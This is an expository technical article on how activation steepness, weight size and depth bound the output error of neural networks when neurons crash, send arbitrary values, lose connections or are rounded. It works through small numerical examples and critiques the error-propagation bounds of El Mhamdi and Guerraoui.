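# How Lipschitz constants, large weights and depth affect neural network robustness

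## What robustness means and the quantities used to estimate it

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, and a large set of stored numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task. Its robustness is the extent to which its output stays near the normal value when a neuron stops working, a stored number changes, or the input is slightly altered. An engineer can measure robustness by causing such faults and recording the output. There are usually far too many possible faults to try them all, so researchers have also looked for ways to estimate robustness from the network's own numbers alone. These estimates use how steeply each neuron responds to its input, how large the stored numbers are, and how many stages of neurons a signal passes through.

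### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network sends signals only from input to output. For example, a small network might have two inputs, two neurons and one output. Neuron A multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by −2, then adds the products. Neuron B multiplies the same inputs by 1 and 2 and adds the products. These multipliers are called synaptic weights, or weights. Each neuron then passes its sum through an activation function, which is a fixed nonlinear function. Without it, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is an activation function that leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With the input (1, 0.5), neuron A gets 2 − 1 = 1 and neuron B gets 1 + 1 = 2, and ReLU changes neither. The output node weights A by 3 and B by 0.5, so the network returns 3 × 1 +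 0.5 × 2 = 4.

The other activation function used here is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. With sigmoids in place of ReLUs, the same input gives about 2.63. In most networks, each neuron also adds a constant, called its bias, to the sum before activation, but the biases here are zero.

Neurons A and B form a layer. Practical networks stack many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and depth is the number of layers. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) counts neither the inputs nor the output node as layers, so by its convention the example has depth 1, even though it has two sets of weights.

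### Failed neurons, altered weights and altered inputs

In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's model, a neuron can fail in two ways. In a crash, it stops sending, and the neurons after it receive 0 as its output. In a Byzantine failure (the term comes from distributed computing), it sends an arbitrary value. The model gives every connection a fixed capacity, which limits the size of the values it can carry. Without this limit, no network would tolerate even one Byzantine neuron, because a faulty neuron in the last layer could always send a value large enough to outweigh the rest.

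Weights can change while every neuron keeps working, for instance through a manufacturing defect or an ageing memory cell. A dead connection is equivalent to a weight of 0. Inputs can change through noise, or someone can change them on purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The table shows how each kind of disturbance, applied one at a time, affects the ReLU network above, starting from the input (1, 0.5).

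| Disturbance | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Neuron A crashes | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron B crashes | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron A turns Byzantine and sends 5 | 16 | 12 |
| A's first weight drops from 2 to 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The input moves to (0.9, 0.6) | 2.85 | 1.15 |

In each of these cases, an error enters the network and the later weights magnify it, but the error that enters is a different quantity each time. A network can therefore be insensitive to its inputs and still be fragile when it loses neurons. For example, a third neuron with incoming weights of zero and a bias of 10 outputs 10 whatever the input, so no change to the input can disturb the network through it. If that neuron crashes, however, the output shifts by 10 times its outgoing weight.

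Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small image-recognition network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave one version adversarial training, which mixes deliberately altered images into the training data, and it still classified about 91% of images correctly under the stronger of two attacks. But when they set growing shares of the weights to zero, this version's accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a smaller share than the normally trained version's did, and the gap was noticeable beyond 20%. The results were noisy, however. With 40% of weights at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70% accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points. One small network cannot establish a general trade-off, but it is enough to show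 that we cannot safely assume, without further argument, that a network robust to altered inputs is also robust to altered weights.

### Worst case, average case and the error budget

The table covers one input. A measure of the whole network's robustness has to combine results across many inputs and possible faults. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use a worst-case definition, in which a network tolerates a given number of failures if its output stays within the required accuracy for every input and every choice of that many neurons. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) relaxes this to an average over inputs and choices of failed neurons. It uses Ω (Omega) for the output error measured when chosen neurons are switched off, and reports the maximum of Ω, its average, and an intermediate version that takes the most damaging crash for each input and then averages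 over inputs.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose that both inputs of the example range evenly between 0 and 1 and that one neuron crashes. The maximum of Ω is 6, when A crashes on the input (1, 0). The intermediate version is about 1.47, and the plain average is 0.875, about a seventh of the maximum. The maximum is relevant when an attacker can choose which neuron to disable. Radiation damages neurons at random, so the average may be more useful for a large batch of chips, although it gives no guarantee for any single chip.

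Either standard presupposes that the network has more neurons than it needs. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that a network with only the minimum number of neurons required for its accuracy cannot lose any of them. Real networks nearly always have more than the minimum, a condition called over-provisioning, but designers rarely know the minimum because they know the target function only through examples. The practical way to express the surplus is as an error budget. If the specification allows an error of 0.15 and the intact network has an error of 0.05, failures can add at most 0.10 to the error without breaking the specification.

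### Lipschitz constants, norms and the margin

Estimating robustness requires a limit on how fast errors can grow. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For f(x) = x² with inputs between 0 and 1, the difference x² − y² equals (x + y)(x − y), and x + y never exceeds 2, so L = 2. With inputs between 0 and 10 the constant is 20, and over all real numbers no finite constant exists. The Lipschitz constant therefore depends on both the function and the range of inputs. The constant for a neighbourhood of one input is called a local Lipschitz constant, and it can be much smaller than the constant for the full range.

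The activation coefficient K is the Lipschitz constant of a single neuron's activation function, which equals the curve's steepest slope. ReLU has K = 1. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this value and check it numerically, because an earlier paper had reported 1. Their table also gives 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and about 1.13 for GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. An upper bound computed with K = 1 for the sigmoid is still valid, but if the calculation multiplies by K once per layer, the bound is four times too high after one sigmoid layer and about a thousand times too high after five.

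K describes a single neuron and does not include the weights. The Lipschitz constant of the network covers the whole mapping from input to output, including the weights, and can differ widely from K. Computing it requires choosing how to measure a change in several inputs at once. In the last row of the table, the first input falls by 0.1 and the second rises by 0.1. The maximum norm is the size of the largest single change, here 0.1. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

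Where both neurons are active, the example network reduces to 6.5 times the first input minus 5 times the second. For inputs between 0 and 1, its Lipschitz constant is 8.2 (the square root of 6.5² + 5²) if the input change is measured with the Euclidean norm and 11.5 (6.5 + 5) if it is measured with the maximum norm. K is 1 throughout. Both constants are correct, but comparing two networks is meaningless unless their constants use the same norm.

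A layer's weights form a matrix, a table with one row per neuron. The spectral norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measured in Euclidean length. For the four weights leading into A and B, the spectral norm is 3. The vector (1, −2), for example, becomes (6, −3), which is three times as long. The two output weights have a spectral norm of about 3.04. Multiplying 3 by 3.04 gives about 9.1, which is an upper bound on the true constant of 8.2. Computing this bound requires no search through the inputs.

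A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Its margin on a given input is the gap between the two highest scores, which determines how much the scores can change before the classification does. Suppose the output of the example is the score for one class, and a second class has a fixed score of 3. At (1, 0.5) the margin is 4 − 3 = 1. The altered input in the table lowers the first score to 2.85, so the classifier picks the second class. Since the score changes at most 8.2 times as fast as the input, an altered input within the allowed range must be at a Euclidean distance of at least 1/8.2, about 0.12, to lower the first score to 3. When both scores vary with the input, the calculation has to bound the change in their difference.

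### Why testing does not suffice

El Mhamdi and colleagues use the example of a satellite to explain why such estimates are needed. Its chip has only 150 neurons, and solar radiation may destroy up to 50 of them over ten years. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways to choose 50 neurons out of 150, and a complete test would have to run each resulting network on every possible input. They note that for a chip with a million neurons, the number of runs would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

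Their own experiments soon reached the same limit. They measured Ω in a network with a single layer of 48 neurons, testing every combination of up to five crashed neurons on 60,000 images of digits. This required about 10^11 runs and roughly two months of computing. They estimated that eight crashed neurons would take more than four months even on 100 processor cores.

The argument is strongest for the worst case, where the one untested combination might be the harmful one. It is weaker for the average error, which can be estimated quite well from a random sample of a few thousand failure patterns, run on representative inputs, no matter how many patterns exist in total. An estimate from the weights is still faster and doesn't require data. El Mhamdi and colleagues stress that a designer could submit a network's weights and receive an estimate without disclosing the training set or even the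 task.

### From the fault-tolerance research of the 1990s to the claim of 2017

Research on failing neurons predates deep learning. Neti, Schneider and Young (1992), in *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks*, wanted a network with a guaranteed level of fault tolerance to model how the auditory system locates sounds. They defined fault tolerance formally and imposed it as a constraint while solving for the weights. The resulting networks also generalized better than networks trained with ordinary backpropagation, the standard method. Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993), in *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied the destruction of neurons, showed that ordinary backpropagation does not maximize robustness, and proposed a modified algorithm. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2016), in the slides of a talk also titled *When Neurons Fail*, list this work alongside dropout, the now common practice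 of switching off random neurons during training. Kerlirzin and Réfrégier (1995), in *Theoretical investigation of the robustness of multilayer perceptrons*, analysed linear networks with one hidden layer. Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, added redundancy by replicating hidden neurons.

Interest in neuron failures faded in the mid-1990s, along with interest in neural networks generally. There was also less reason to worry about single neurons in networks that run as software, because the machine fails rather than an individual neuron. Neuromorphic hardware changed that because it builds neurons and connections as physical circuits, each of which can break separately. By 2017 IBM had demonstrated image recognition on such chips at 25 to 275 milliwatts. In *Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks*, Torres-Huitzil and Girau (2017)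 gave the declining reliability of semiconductor components as another reason to study these failures. The field is now sizeable. The revised version of *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a systematic review, covers 220 articles from January 2019 to March 2024. Some projects treat the single neuron as the unit of failure, such as the platform in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (2025), which runs each neuron on its own microcomputer.

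El Mhamdi and colleagues, who had neuromorphic chips in mind, argue that three properties control how an error spreads from failed neurons to the output: the activation coefficient K, the distribution of large weights, and depth. In their account, robust networks have low and evenly distributed weights, and if they must be deep, they use an activation function with a low K or a narrow steep part. They recommend shallow networks when K is below 1 and deep ones when K is above 1, which seems puzzling because repeated multiplication by a number below 1 should shrink an error. They combine the three properties in a formula, Erf, which developed from an earlier worst-case bound called Fep (forward error propagation), and present it as a safe estimate of the measured error Ω. Their proofs and experiments concern crashed neurons, and the networks in the experiments had at most 48 neurons.

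## How an error at a failed neuron reaches the output

A working neuron that receives a wrong value multiplies the error by a weight and adds it to any other errors that arrive. Its activation function then multiplies the total error by at most K, its Lipschitz constant. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui apply these two steps at each layer, from the failed neurons to the output, to get an upper limit on the error at the output. The calculation uses only K, the width of each layer, the largest weight into each layer, and an assumed number of failures per layer.

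### One layer and its error budget

When a neuron crashes in a network with a single layer of sigmoid neurons, the output loses that neuron's contribution, which is its outgoing weight times the value it would have sent. A sigmoid's value never exceeds 1, so the output changes by at most w_max, the largest absolute weight between the layer and the output. If f neurons crash, the output changes by at most f × w_max.

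This change has to fit into the error budget ε − ε′, where ε is the error that the specification allows and ε′ is the error of the intact network. The network therefore tolerates any f crashes as long as

f ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max.

With the earlier budget of 0.10 and a largest weight of 0.02, any five neurons can crash. The formula does not include the number of neurons in the layer, so extra neurons help only if they lower the intact error or let the network compute the same function with smaller weights.

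The rule requires ε′, which designers rarely know exactly. In their experiments on random networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues treat each network as a perfect approximation of itself, so ε′ is 0 and ε is the permitted change from the network's normal output. A designer can do the same with a trained network.

When the weights are uneven, the rule allows far fewer crashes than the network can tolerate. Suppose one outgoing weight is 0.1, a hundred others are 0.001, and the budget is 0.15. The rule allows one crash, since 0.15/0.1 is 1.5. But the network tolerates any 51 crashes, because the 51 largest weights, the large one and fifty small ones, add up to 0.15. Adding the f largest absolute weights, instead of multiplying the largest by f, gives the answer 51 and requires no further information about the network.

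### Through the later layers

In a deeper network, an early failure reaches the output through neurons that work correctly but receive wrong values. Let e_l be the largest error in the output of any working neuron in layer l. A working neuron in the next layer receives errors from the failed neurons in layer l and from the working ones, so its own error is at most

e_(l+1) = K × w_(l+1) × [f_l × C + (N_l − f_l) × e_l].

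The first layer receives correct inputs, so e_1 = 0. The output node only adds, so the last step has no factor K. Substituting each line into the next gives Fep, the forward error propagation:

Fep = C × Σ (l = 1 to L) of [ f_l × K^(L−l) × w_(L+1) × Π (m = l+1 to L) of (N_m − f_m) × w_m ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | number of layers, without the inputs and the output node |
| N_l | number of neurons in layer l |
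| f_l | number of failed neurons in layer l |
| w_l | largest absolute weight on the connections into layer l; w_(L+1) is the largest into the output node |
| K | activation coefficient |
| C | largest error in the value that a failed neuron sends; 1 for a crashed sigmoid neuron |

The sum Σ has one term for each layer that contains failures. The product Π accounts for how that layer's error propagates through the later layers, and for the last layer it is empty and equals 1. The formula subtracts the number of failed neurons f_m from the width because each failed neuron already contributes its full error C in its own layer's term, regardless of its input.

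Suppose a network has two layers of 10 sigmoid neurons and all its weights are 0.1. If one neuron in the last layer crashes, the output changes by at most 0.1. If one neuron in the first layer crashes, each of the ten second-layer neurons changes by at most 0.1K, where K is the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant, and together they change the output by at most 10 × 0.1 × 0.1K = 0.1K. This bound is 0.025 for the standard sigmoid, with K = 1/4, and 0.4 for a sigmoid steepened to K = 4.

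Moving a failure one layer further from the output therefore multiplies its contribution by K times the width times the largest weight. In the example, the width times the largest weight is 1, so the factor is K. With 100 neurons per layer and the same weights, the factor would be 10K, or 2.5 for the standard sigmoid. An activation coefficient K below 1 does not guarantee that errors shrink on the way to the output.

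El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's condition for tolerating a set of failures is that Fep does not exceed the budget ε − ε′. The condition applies to the number of failures in each layer, since a single total would hide large differences between layers. With a budget of 0.1 and K = 1/4, the example network tolerates four crashes in the first layer or one in the last. With K = 4, it still tolerates one in the last layer but none in the first. The tolerated crashes use up the budget exactly. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's 2017 paper requires Fep to be strictly smaller than the budget, which would rule them out, but their 2016 technical report allows equality, and the derivation supports this.

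The same calculation applies to slow neurons, because a neuron that counts a missing signal as 0 computes the same output whether the sender is late or has crashed. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui propose using this to speed up computation. In the example with K = 1/4, each second-layer neuron could proceed after receiving six of its ten signals, and the output would still stay within the budget.

They also use Fep to argue that for any fixed set of failures, a suitable network exists whose intact error is as close to the allowed error as desired. Their proof fixes the largest weights and makes the layers wide enough to meet the condition. But at fixed weights, widening a layer never lowers Fep and usually raises it. The conclusion still holds if the weights shrink as the layers grow. Replacing each neuron with m copies and dividing the outgoing weights by m leaves the network's function unchanged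 and reduces Fep to 1/m of its value or slightly more, since the failed neurons now make up a smaller share of each layer. This is a form of the replication that Phatak and Koren studied in 1995. In the example, with 20 neurons per layer and weights of 0.05, a last-layer crash changes the output by at most 0.05 and a first-layer crash by at most 0.05K.

### What "tight" means

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bounds tight, meaning that some network with the given widths, largest weights and K reaches the bound or comes arbitrarily close to it. For other networks, the bound may be far above the true worst case. Their proof for one layer assumes an input at which several unfavourable conditions coincide: the crashed neurons all have the largest weight with the same sign, they would all have sent values near 1, and the intact network is already near its maximum error in the same direction.

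For a deeper network to reach the bound, every later neuron must also operate on the steepest part of its activation function. A sigmoid is steepest at only one point, so it always multiplies an error by less than K. In the two-layer example, we can choose the biases so that a first-layer crash moves each second-layer sum from 0.05 to −0.05, centred on the steepest point. For K = 1/4, the output then changes by just under the bound of 0.025. For K = 4, it changes by 0.38, compared with a bound of 0.4. For K = 40, the bound is 4, but the output can change by at most 1, because each of the ten second-layer neurons can change by at most 1 and their outgoing weights add up to 1.

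*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes the earlier bound as tight for a network with the fewest neurons. How close a wider network comes to its bound also depends on its weights. The example with evenly distributed weights stays close to its bound when we replicate its neurons, whereas a network of the same width with a few large weights can be far below its bound.

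The same weights can give a sharper bound. Fep assumes that every connection into a layer has the largest weight. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) instead adds up the absolute weights into each neuron and uses the largest of these row sums. The largest row sum is at most the number of incoming connections times the largest weight, and it can be far smaller.

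The difference is greatest in convolutional networks, where each neuron receives signals from only a small patch of the previous layer. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui expect less restrictive bounds for such networks, but the change they specify, taking the largest weight within one patch, gives the same number as before. The improvement comes from counting each neuron's incoming connections. With a 3 × 3 patch there are nine, and this can replace the full width of the previous layer, which may be thousands.

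### Byzantine neurons and the meaning of C

If connections can carry any value, a single Byzantine neuron in the last layer can push the output error past any allowed limit, even if its outgoing weight is tiny. For example, with a weight of 0.001 and an allowed error of 0.15, the output is out of specification if the value the neuron sends is off by more than 150 with the appropriate sign.

This argument depends on the neuron's position. In a network of sigmoids, a Byzantine neuron in an earlier layer can at most drive the neurons after it to 0 or 1. In the two-layer example, the output would change by no more than 1 even if a first-layer neuron sent a value of one million. Fep does not include this ceiling and grows in proportion to C. ReLU has no ceiling, so a Byzantine neuron in any layer with an active path to the output can do unlimited damage.

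El Mhamdi and Guerraoui justify a finite capacity with results from biophysics and neuroscience on how much a nerve connection can transmit. In an analogue circuit, the supply voltage sets a similar limit. Software also has a formal limit, but it is too large to be useful, since a standard 32-bit floating-point number can reach about 3 × 10^38. A useful bound would require the program to clip the values that neurons exchange.

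The proof also misuses the capacity C, which the paper defines as the largest absolute value that a Byzantine neuron can send. The change in the output depends on the difference between the value sent and the correct value. The proof writes the faulty value as y + λ, where y is the correct value and λ is the error. For a single layer, the output should then change by the weight times λ, but the proof uses the weight times (y + λ) and replaces y + λ with C.

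In the small ReLU network from the beginning, neuron A should send 1 on the input (1, 0.5), and its outgoing weight is 3. If the capacity is 5 and A sends −5, the output falls from 4 to −14. That is a change of 18, but Fep with C = 5 allows for only 3 × 5 = 15.

Letting C stand for the largest deviation, as in the table above, corrects the formula. If a connection can carry values between −5 and 5 and the correct value lies between 0 and 1, the deviation can reach 6. In general, the largest deviation is the capacity plus 1 for a sigmoid neuron, and the capacity plus the neuron's largest normal output for ReLU. For sigmoids, this correction doubles the bound when the capacity is 1 and raises it by 1% when the capacity is 100. The original formula is correct for sigmoids if the hardware can carry only values from 0 up to a capacity of at least 1. It is also correct for crashes, because a crashed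 neuron sends 0 and its deviation is the value it should have sent.

### Failed connections

A connection can fail while the neurons at both ends keep working. The error then enters the sum of the receiving neuron, whose activation function multiplies it by at most K. From there it spreads like an error at the receiving neuron itself. If a failed connection into layer l adds an error of at most s to the receiving sum, the output changes by at most

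s × K^(L+1−l) × Π (m = l+1 to L+1) of N_m × w_m,

where N_(L+1) = 1 stands for the output node. For several failed connections, the bounds add up.

When a connection between sigmoid neurons goes dead, s is at most the connection's weight. In the two-layer example, a dead connection between the layers therefore changes the output by at most 0.1 × K × 0.1 = 0.01K. This is a tenth of the bound for a first-layer crash, because a crash has the same effect as losing all ten of the neuron's outgoing connections.

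El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's theorem for connections differs from this formula in two ways, and each can make its bound too low. One is that the theorem multiplies the error by the layer's largest weight, although their preparatory lemma adds the error after the weight has acted. Multiplying is correct if the fault changes the value before the weight scales it. If the fault occurs after the weight, the theorem's bound in the example is ten times too low.

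The theorem also subtracts the number of failed connections from the number of neurons, as if a neuron with one bad connection no longer passed on other errors. If 20 of the 100 connections between the example's two layers fail, the formula gives 10 − 20 = −10 working neurons. A single failed connection into the output node makes the corresponding factor 1 − 1 = 0, which removes the contribution of all failures in earlier layers. Keeping the full width N_m in the product fixes both problems.

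Many weights may also change at once, by small amounts. The change in each product of weight and signal is then the old weight times the change in the signal, plus the change in the weight times the new signal. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* uses a bound of this kind, which multiplies the size of each layer's weight changes by the row sums of the altered weights in earlier layers and of the original weights in later ones. With sigmoids, the new signal is still at most 1, so the bound does not need the earlier layers' weights. With ReLU, the altered weights may enlarge the signal, and a bound based only on the original signals could be too low.

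### Reduced precision

Storing each neuron's output with fewer digits disturbs the whole network slightly. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat this as an error of at most r_l at every neuron of layer l. The recursion is the same as before, except that every neuron adds its own rounding error to the error it inherits. The output then changes by at most

Σ (l = 1 to L) of [ r_l × K^(L−l) × Π (m = l to L) of N_m × w_(m+1) ].

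If the hardware stores each sigmoid output in 8 bits, it can represent 256 levels between 0 and 1, and rounding to the nearest one causes an error of at most 1/510, about 0.002. In the two-layer example, the bound on the output error is (1 + K)/510, which is about 0.0025 for K = 1/4 and 0.0098 for K = 4. Rounding all 20 neurons is therefore far less harmful in the worst case than losing one neuron in the last layer.

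The formula is correct if the hardware rounds after the activation function. But the paper's proof adds the rounding error before the activation function, which would give each term one more factor of K. The printed bound still holds when K is below 1, because the extra factor would only lower it. When K = 4, rounding errors of the same size before the activation function could change the output by up to 0.039, four times the printed bound.

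The theorem also leaves out the rounding of weights, which usually accompanies the rounding of signals. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) covers both by replacing the layers of a full-precision network with rounded ones, one at a time. The Lipschitz constants of the later layers limit how much the error from each replacement can grow. Adding up the limits for all the replacements gives a bound on the error of the fully rounded network. Rounding a signal adds a further error in the layer where it occurs.

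Fep and related bounds treat all errors as if they pushed the output in the same direction. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the possible values in more detail with a zonotope, which is a central value plus a set of error terms that each vary within fixed limits. The method carries zonotopes through both the original and the rounded network and then takes the difference. Several neurons can share an error term, so errors with a common origin can partly cancel when a later neuron combines them. This method needs more computation than Fep, and its bound holds only for a particular pair of networks over a stated range of inputs.

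### Erf and the average case

For crashes, El Mhamdi and colleagues write the same formula with a separate constant C_l for each layer, the largest output of any neuron in that layer, and call it Erf:

Erf = Σ (l = 1 to L) of [ C_l × f_l × K^(L−l) × w_(L+1) × Π (m = l+1 to L) of (N_m − f_m) × w_m ]

With sigmoids, every C_l is 1, and Erf equals Fep for crashes. The separate constants extend the formula to ReLU, whose outputs have no fixed maximum. In the small ReLU network, with inputs between 0 and 1, neuron A outputs at most 2 and neuron B at most 3, so C_1 = 3. For one crash, Erf is 3 × 3 = 9, while the true maximum error is 6. The bound is too high because it multiplies B's largest output by A's outgoing weight.

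For ReLU, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest setting C_l to the diameter of the input space times K. This leaves out the incoming weights, so for the small network it gives about 1.4, less than half of B's maximum output. A safe value has to include those weights, which also changes how Erf depends on K. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the slope of every neuron by K multiplies the outputs of layer l by K^l. Together with the factor K^(L−l) in the formula, this makes every term grow as K^L, however far the crash is from the output.

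Erf bounds the worst-case change in the output. To bound the average change, suppose f random neurons crash in a single layer of N neurons. Each neuron then fails with probability f/N, so the expected change in the output is at most f/N times C_1 times the sum of all absolute weights. This equals f × C_1 × w_av, where w_av is the mean absolute weight. For one crash in the small ReLU network, the bound is 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 and the true average is 0.875.

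For deeper networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues define Erf_av by replacing each layer's largest weight in Erf with that layer's mean absolute weight. In their second theorem, they state that the expected error never exceeds Erf_av. To prove this, they multiply the expected error at a layer's neurons by the mean weight leading out of them. This would be valid if errors and outgoing weights were unrelated, but the mean of the product is larger than the product of the means when neurons with larger errors tend to have larger outgoing weights.

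A network with four neurons refutes the theorem. Two first-layer ReLU neurons always output 1, because their incoming weights are 0 and their biases are 1. Each connects to neuron A in the second layer with weight 1 and to neuron B with weight 0. A connects to the output with weight 0.5 and B with weight 0. When no neuron fails, A outputs 2 and the network outputs 1. If either first-layer neuron crashes, A drops to 1 and the network's output to 0.5. The output changes by 0.5 for either crash and for every input, so the average change is also 0.5.

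The mean weight into the second layer is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the mean weight into the output is 0.25. With K = 1, C_1 = 1 and two working neurons in the second layer, Erf_av is 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.25, half the true average. Erf uses the largest weights, so it is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, which is still a valid bound.

The underestimate can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each layer has n neurons, every first-layer neuron feeds only A, with weight 1, and only A feeds the output, again with weight 0.5. If a first-layer neuron crashes, the output still changes by 0.5, but Erf_av falls to 0.5/n. With 100 neurons per layer, Erf_av is 100 times too low.

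If we instead give A the output weight 0 and B the weight 0.5, a crash changes nothing, although Erf_av stays at 0.25. The output error averaged over the two arrangements is exactly 0.25. Erf_av is reasonable when large weights in successive layers line up only by chance, as in networks with independent random weights. Training may well break this condition, because backpropagation scales the updates to a neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weights, so a neuron with large outgoing weights tends to receive larger updates. How often this alignment makes Erf_av fail in trained networks is an empirical question, and a proof for the general case would have to assume that the alignment is absent.

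In a supplement to the 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues restate the formula in a form that avoids the problem, although they present it as the 2017 formula. For each layer, they compute the mean absolute weight into each neuron and take the largest mean. In the counterexample, this value is 1 for the second layer, because of A, and 0.25 for the output node. The bound becomes 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, which is correct.

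They also prove a sharper bound that accounts for the individual paths. They compute it by replacing every weight with its absolute value and multiplying the resulting matrices. In the counterexample, each first-layer neuron reaches the output with a combined weight of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 0.5, which equals the true change. The calculation takes about as long as running the network once, so there is little reason to prefer Erf_av when the full weights are available.

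There is probably no practical formula for the exact average error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that computing the expected error under random crashes is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Their proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero. The integers are the inputs, crashes remove some of them, and the network responds only if the rest sum to zero. For the approximate version, the proof multiplies this response by a very large factor, so that one extremely rare pattern of crashes dominates the average. A random sample of failure patterns would almost certainly miss that pattern. Sampling remains practical for networks whose output stays within moderate limits, because no single rare pattern can contribute much to their average error.

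## The steepness of the activation function

The activation coefficient K is easy to change because a designer can rescale the activation function without changing the weights. The standard sigmoid has a maximum slope of 1/4, and replacing sigmoid(x) with sigmoid(4Kx) changes that slope to K. For ReLU, multiplying the output by K makes the slope K for all positive inputs. Ignoring the weights, three later layers can multiply an error by up to 8 if K = 2, and they divide it by at least 8 if K = 1/2.

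El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the effect of K on random networks with four layers of four neurons and a single output. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, switched off neurons in every possible combination, and plotted the output error Ω against K. The error grew as K^4 with ReLU, whereas it rose and then levelled off with sigmoids.

### Why the error levels off with sigmoids

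A sigmoid is steep only near zero. The tuned version has at least half its steepest slope when the sum is within 0.44/K of zero. That distance is 1.76 for the standard sigmoid and 0.044 for K = 10. Outside this interval, the neuron soon saturates, so its output is so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in the sum has almost no effect. At a sum of 3, the slope is about 0.045 for the standard sigmoid but only about 0.000025 for K = 1. Raising K therefore makes a neuron less sensitive at most sums, even though its steepest slope increases.

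A crash, however, can cause a large error. It can remove a value of almost 1, and the weights in these random networks have an average size of about 4. The next neuron's sum can then shift by 4 or more, enough to cross the steep part of the sigmoid and switch the neuron's output from 1 to 0. But because sigmoid outputs stay between 0 and 1, the network's output error cannot exceed the sum of the four absolute output weights, typically about 16. The measured error has to level off below that value, while Fep keeps growing with K.

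To limit the average error, it is therefore reasonable to follow the advice of El Mhamdi and colleagues and choose an activation function with a narrow steep part when a low K is impractical. This gives no protection in the worst case, because some input may still put several neurons on the steep part at once.

They also report that the sigmoid error follows K^4 when K is far below 1, which the theory does not predict. An error crosses at most three later layers, so the highest power should be K^3. The average error should also level off at low K if it includes crashes in the last layer. Every sigmoid outputs about 1/2 when K is close to 0, so a crash there changes the output by about half the neuron's outgoing weight, regardless of K.

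### What the K^4 result for ReLU means

The ReLU error also grew as K^4 rather than K^3, but here the reason is clear. Without biases, K scales the normal signals as well as the errors (see the discussion of Erf). The output of a four-layer network therefore grows by a factor of K^4 whether or not neurons have crashed, and so does the difference between the intact and damaged outputs.

The one-layer ReLU network from the beginning shows this on a smaller scale. It returns 4 on the input (1, 0.5), and the output falls by 3 if neuron A crashes. With K = 2, it returns 8 and the output falls by 6. The absolute error doubles, but the network loses three quarters of its output in both cases.

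In a classifier, K multiplies every class score by the same factor, with or without crashes, so the order of the scores stays the same. A four-layer network with K = 10 has 10,000 times the absolute error of the same network with K = 1, yet the two assign every input to the same class after the same crashes. The absolute error matters when an output has fixed units, such as a signal that controls a motor, but the network with K = 10 would then send a signal 10,000 times too large even without crashes.

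Biases break the exact scaling because they do not grow with the signals. Multiplying the biases in layer l by K^(l−1) restores it. The model of El Mhamdi and colleagues includes biases, but they found a slope of exactly K^4, so the biases in their random networks were probably zero or too small to matter.

A fair test of K would compare networks that compute the same function. We can build such a pair by giving every ReLU a slope of K and dividing its incoming weights and bias by K. Each neuron then outputs the same value as before, and each crash does the same damage. For sigmoids, we divide by 4K to compensate for the change from sigmoid(x) to sigmoid(4Kx). Fep is consistent with this because each factor K multiplies the largest weight into one layer, and dividing that weight by K leaves the product unchanged.

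We can therefore infer little about robustness from K unless we also know the weights. A network with K = 1/4 and weights of 4 can behave identically to one with K = 1 and weights of 1. A low K helps if something prevents the weights from growing to compensate, such as hardware that can store only small weights or a training method that penalizes large ones.

### The cost in training

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui expected a low K to make training slower and to require more neurons, because a neuron with a flat activation function responds almost equally to different inputs. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this on networks of three layers with 14 neurons each, which they tried to train to 95% accuracy on the MNIST digits. As K approached 0, training did not converge even after far more than 1,000 passes through the data. It did not converge for K above 1 either.

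Between these extremes, the results were too noisy to show a trend. They trained networks 100 times at each of nine values of K from 0.1 to 0.3, and the standard deviation of the number of passes was about as large as the mean. The data did not support their idea that a steeper activation function might make training easier. They concluded that each task has some favourable value of K and that a designer who lowers K for robustness may move away from it.

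Part of this drawback may come from the training settings. The network's function depends on the effective weight v = Kw, the product of K and a weight w. In plain gradient descent, each step changes w by the learning rate times the slope of the error with respect to w, which is K times the slope with respect to v. Since a change in w also changes v by K times as much, the learning rate for v is K² times the one set for w. With K = 0.1, v therefore has a learning rate 100 times smaller than with K = 1, and it also starts ten times smaller if the initial weights are the same.

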